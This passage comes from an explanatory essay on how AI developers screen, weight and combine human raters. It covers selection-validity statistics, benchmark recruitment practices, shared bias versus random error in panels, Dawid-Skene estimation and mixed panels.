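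The number of questions people attempted in the tournament did not predict their accuracy. This number was the tournament's closest measure of voluntary continuation, the behavioural sign of interest described earlier. Nobody measured interest directly, and people who join a forecasting tournament are probably all fairly interested in world affairs, which would make any effect of interest harder to see.

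Past accuracy predicted later accuracy very well. After the first 25 questions had closed, of which forecasters had answered about 15 on average, the researchers picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters. Over the rest of the tournament, the two groups' average scores stayed 0.54 apart, almost twice the standard deviation of individual forecasters' averages (0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between early and later accuracy. Working conditions may explain some of that correlation, because the researchers had randomly put some people in teams, where they did better, and many stayed in the same team.

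### What a weak predictor buys

Suppose that a developer hires the fifth of applicants who score highest on some trait. If the trait and accuracy both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the people hired will be more accurate than the average applicant by

gain = r × φ(0.84) / 0.20 = 1.40r standard deviations

Here 0.84 is the score that cuts off the top fifth, and φ(0.84) is the height of the standard bell curve there. The people hired average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the trait, and r determines how much of this carries over to accuracy.

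Selecting on a trait with r = 0.1 therefore raises mean accuracy by 0.14 standard deviations, and selecting on one with r = 0.5 raises it by 0.70. If applicants are right 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the team hired would be right 76% of the time with the first trait and 81% with the second. Only 56% of the people hired on the weaker trait would be better than the average applicant, compared with 78% on the stronger one. In both cases the developer has to assess five applicants for every one hired.

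No study gives these correlations for raters, but *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compiles them for jobs in general. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Selection method | Average correlation with job performance | Correlation exceeded in about nine settings out of ten | Gain from hiring the top fifth, in standard deviations |
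|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Interests | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.34 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

Work samples, which have applicants do a piece of the job, predict performance only moderately better than measures of interests on average, but much more consistently. They predict it at least somewhat in almost every setting, whereas in some settings people with the "right" interests do slightly worse. Applicants can also easily claim an interest they don't have. An interest questionnaire may still be more useful for choosing trainees, because a work sample can't fairly test skills that people will only learn after they are hired.

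For raters, a work sample could be a short batch of gold items. With the same invented figures as before (an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 8 points), scores on ten items would correlate at about 0.5 with true accuracy, and scores on 50 items at about 0.8. This assumes that raters try as hard on the job as in the test, and that both contain the same kinds of fault.

Tests used in practice are often short. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, gave crowdworkers ten items with a pass mark of 8, and 24 of 33 passed. On a test like this, a rater with 80% accuracy would fail about a third of the time, and one with 65% accuracy would pass about a quarter of the time.

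Stricter tests don't always produce much better work. For the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), raters had to identify the emotion in recordings of speech. In the first pilot, 40% of them passed the entry test, and those who passed were right 55% of the time. In a later pilot with easier test items, 56% passed and accuracy was 59%. The researchers changed other parts of the preparation too, so the easier test may not explain the improvement. They concluded that stricter tests could improve the data slightly but would exclude many raters.

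### How developers and suppliers screen specialists

Developers have published little about how they choose the people whose ratings train their models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of published information, described how OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters but found no further information for GPT-4 and later work. More detail is available about the specialists who write and grade tests of models.

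OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on realistic work tasks, required experts to have at least four years' experience in their occupation and a history of promotion and recognition. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The experts averaged 14 years' experience. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) drew on 49 experts from 12 industries. Suppliers screened candidates with skill tests, interviews by an AI or a recruiter, checks for clear writing, and reviews of their past employers and seniority.

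*AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of AI video production, accepted 20 of about 50 candidates after a portfolio review, a short video interview and a calibration exercise. Candidates needed experience of sustained responsibility for video production, "not only casual editing exposure", a requirement that would exclude most keen amateurs. The researchers chose people from traditional studios, AI film studios, independent work and video AI companies. Those with AI backgrounds also had to know the tools well enough to recognise how they fail.

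Mercor, a company that supplies specialists to AI developers, gives candidates tests that resemble its real projects, and one test can qualify a person for several jobs. The tests cover expertise, problem-solving, following instructions and clear writing. An AI also interviews candidates for about 20 minutes. Mercor's *AI interview* guide calls this interview the "standard and only method for screening candidates", but the company has also advertised for human interviewers. Its *EPM Recruiter* listing says they would interview shortlisted experts in law, finance, healthcare and engineering for a leading AI lab. They would judge each expert's depth of knowledge, communication and suitability for evaluating AI, then recommend advancing, holding or rejecting the candidate.

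Interest in the subject is not one of these criteria, though it may affect who applies and how well they do in the tests. Sackett and colleagues' results suggest that a long career should count for less than the tests and interviews. Requiring a few years of experience could still help keep out people who don't know the field at all. The results also may not apply to AI interviewers, because Sackett and colleagues lacked comparable evidence on newer methods such as recorded video interviews and automated scoring.

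### Averaging removes noise but not shared bias

Suppose that several raters each score an output, and that rater i's score is

score = true value + b + eᵢ

where b is a bias that all the raters share, and eᵢ is the rater's own random error, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Averaging the scores of n raters leaves b unchanged. If the random errors are independent, their variance falls from s² to s²/n. The expected squared error of the panel's average is therefore

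error = b² + s²/n

A panel of enthusiasts might have b = 0.5 and s = 0.5, and a panel of indifferent raters might have b = 0.1 and s = 1.5. These invented numbers represent careful people who share a bias and careless people who have almost none.

| Raters on the panel | Enthusiasts' error | Indifferent raters' error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| 9 | 0.278 | 0.260 |
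| 25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The enthusiasts do better than the indifferent raters on panels of up to eight, but worse on larger panels. If a developer can have only a few people check each medical answer before a patient sees it, careful raters are worth having even if they are somewhat biased. When training a reward model, however, random errors on similar comparisons partly cancel out even if only one person rates each. A shared bias may therefore do more harm in training than one would expect from the number of raters per item.

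The crossover also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the indifferent raters all shared a tenth of their error variance on each item, perhaps because they consulted the same chatbot, their panel would need 119 people to do better than the enthusiasts. Bored raters seem more likely to rely on a chatbot, so averaging may not make up for their carelessness as well as it once did.

### Giving better raters more weight

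A simple majority treats all raters alike. If raters make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on faulty and sound outputs, the best way to combine their verdicts is to give each a weight of

weight = ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the rater's accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One excellent rater should therefore outvote five mediocre ones, though not six.

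Developers can estimate p from gold items, but they can also estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers, as Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed their method for errors in medical records. A typical version starts with the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer and estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Because the method estimates misses and false alarms separately, it can allow for a rater who objects too readily.

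The method assumes that raters make independent mistakes, and it can go badly wrong if they don't. For example, three of five raters giving yes-or-no verdicts might share a bias that makes them all wrong on the same 20% of items and right on the rest, while the other two are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. The biased three always form the majority, so they appear 100% accurate in the first step. The other two agree with the majority only 74% of the time, so they appear less accurate even though they are more accurate. The method then gives the biased three even more weight.

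The same thing can happen when developers choose raters by agreement. For *D2VBench* (2026), a dataset of everyday value dilemmas, raters had to reach a kappa of at least 0.75 with experts' labels on 50 practice items. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. This requirement should exclude careless raters, but it could also exclude careful ones whose values differ from the experts'. Gold items have the same weakness if the people who wrote the answers share a bias.

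Weights are also unreliable for raters who have labelled few items. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated raters' reliability in the MultiPref dataset. The average was 0.65, and most raters were between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. A developer could start new raters near the average and adjust their weights gradually, so that a few early disagreements don't leave a good rater with almost no influence.

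### Mixed panels and recusal

Developers can also reduce shared bias by choosing raters with different biases. In the invented example, eight enthusiasts who all lean the same way have an error of 0.281. If four of them leaned equally far in the opposite direction, the biases would cancel out and the error would fall to 0.031. Real groups rarely have equal and opposite biases, and the truth is not always halfway between their views. But a developer who recruits only surgeons to judge advice on back pain could easily add some physiotherapists.

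Mixing enthusiasts with indifferent raters helps less, but it doesn't require finding people with opposite views. Four of each would have an error of 0.246, slightly lower than eight of either kind, because mixing them reduces the effect of both the enthusiasts' bias and the indifferent raters' carelessness.

Another option is to recuse people from decisions in which they have a stake, as the NIH does with an applicant's coauthors. Recusing everyone close to a subject would probably go too far, because Li's study of grant review suggests that this also removes useful knowledge.

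A developer could instead let a rater with a stake point out faults but not vote on the verdict. Other raters would then check each reported fault, which is usually easier than finding it. This would filter out many of the first rater's false alarms but not reveal the faults they missed, so someone without the same stake would also have to read the outputs the first rater didn't complain about.
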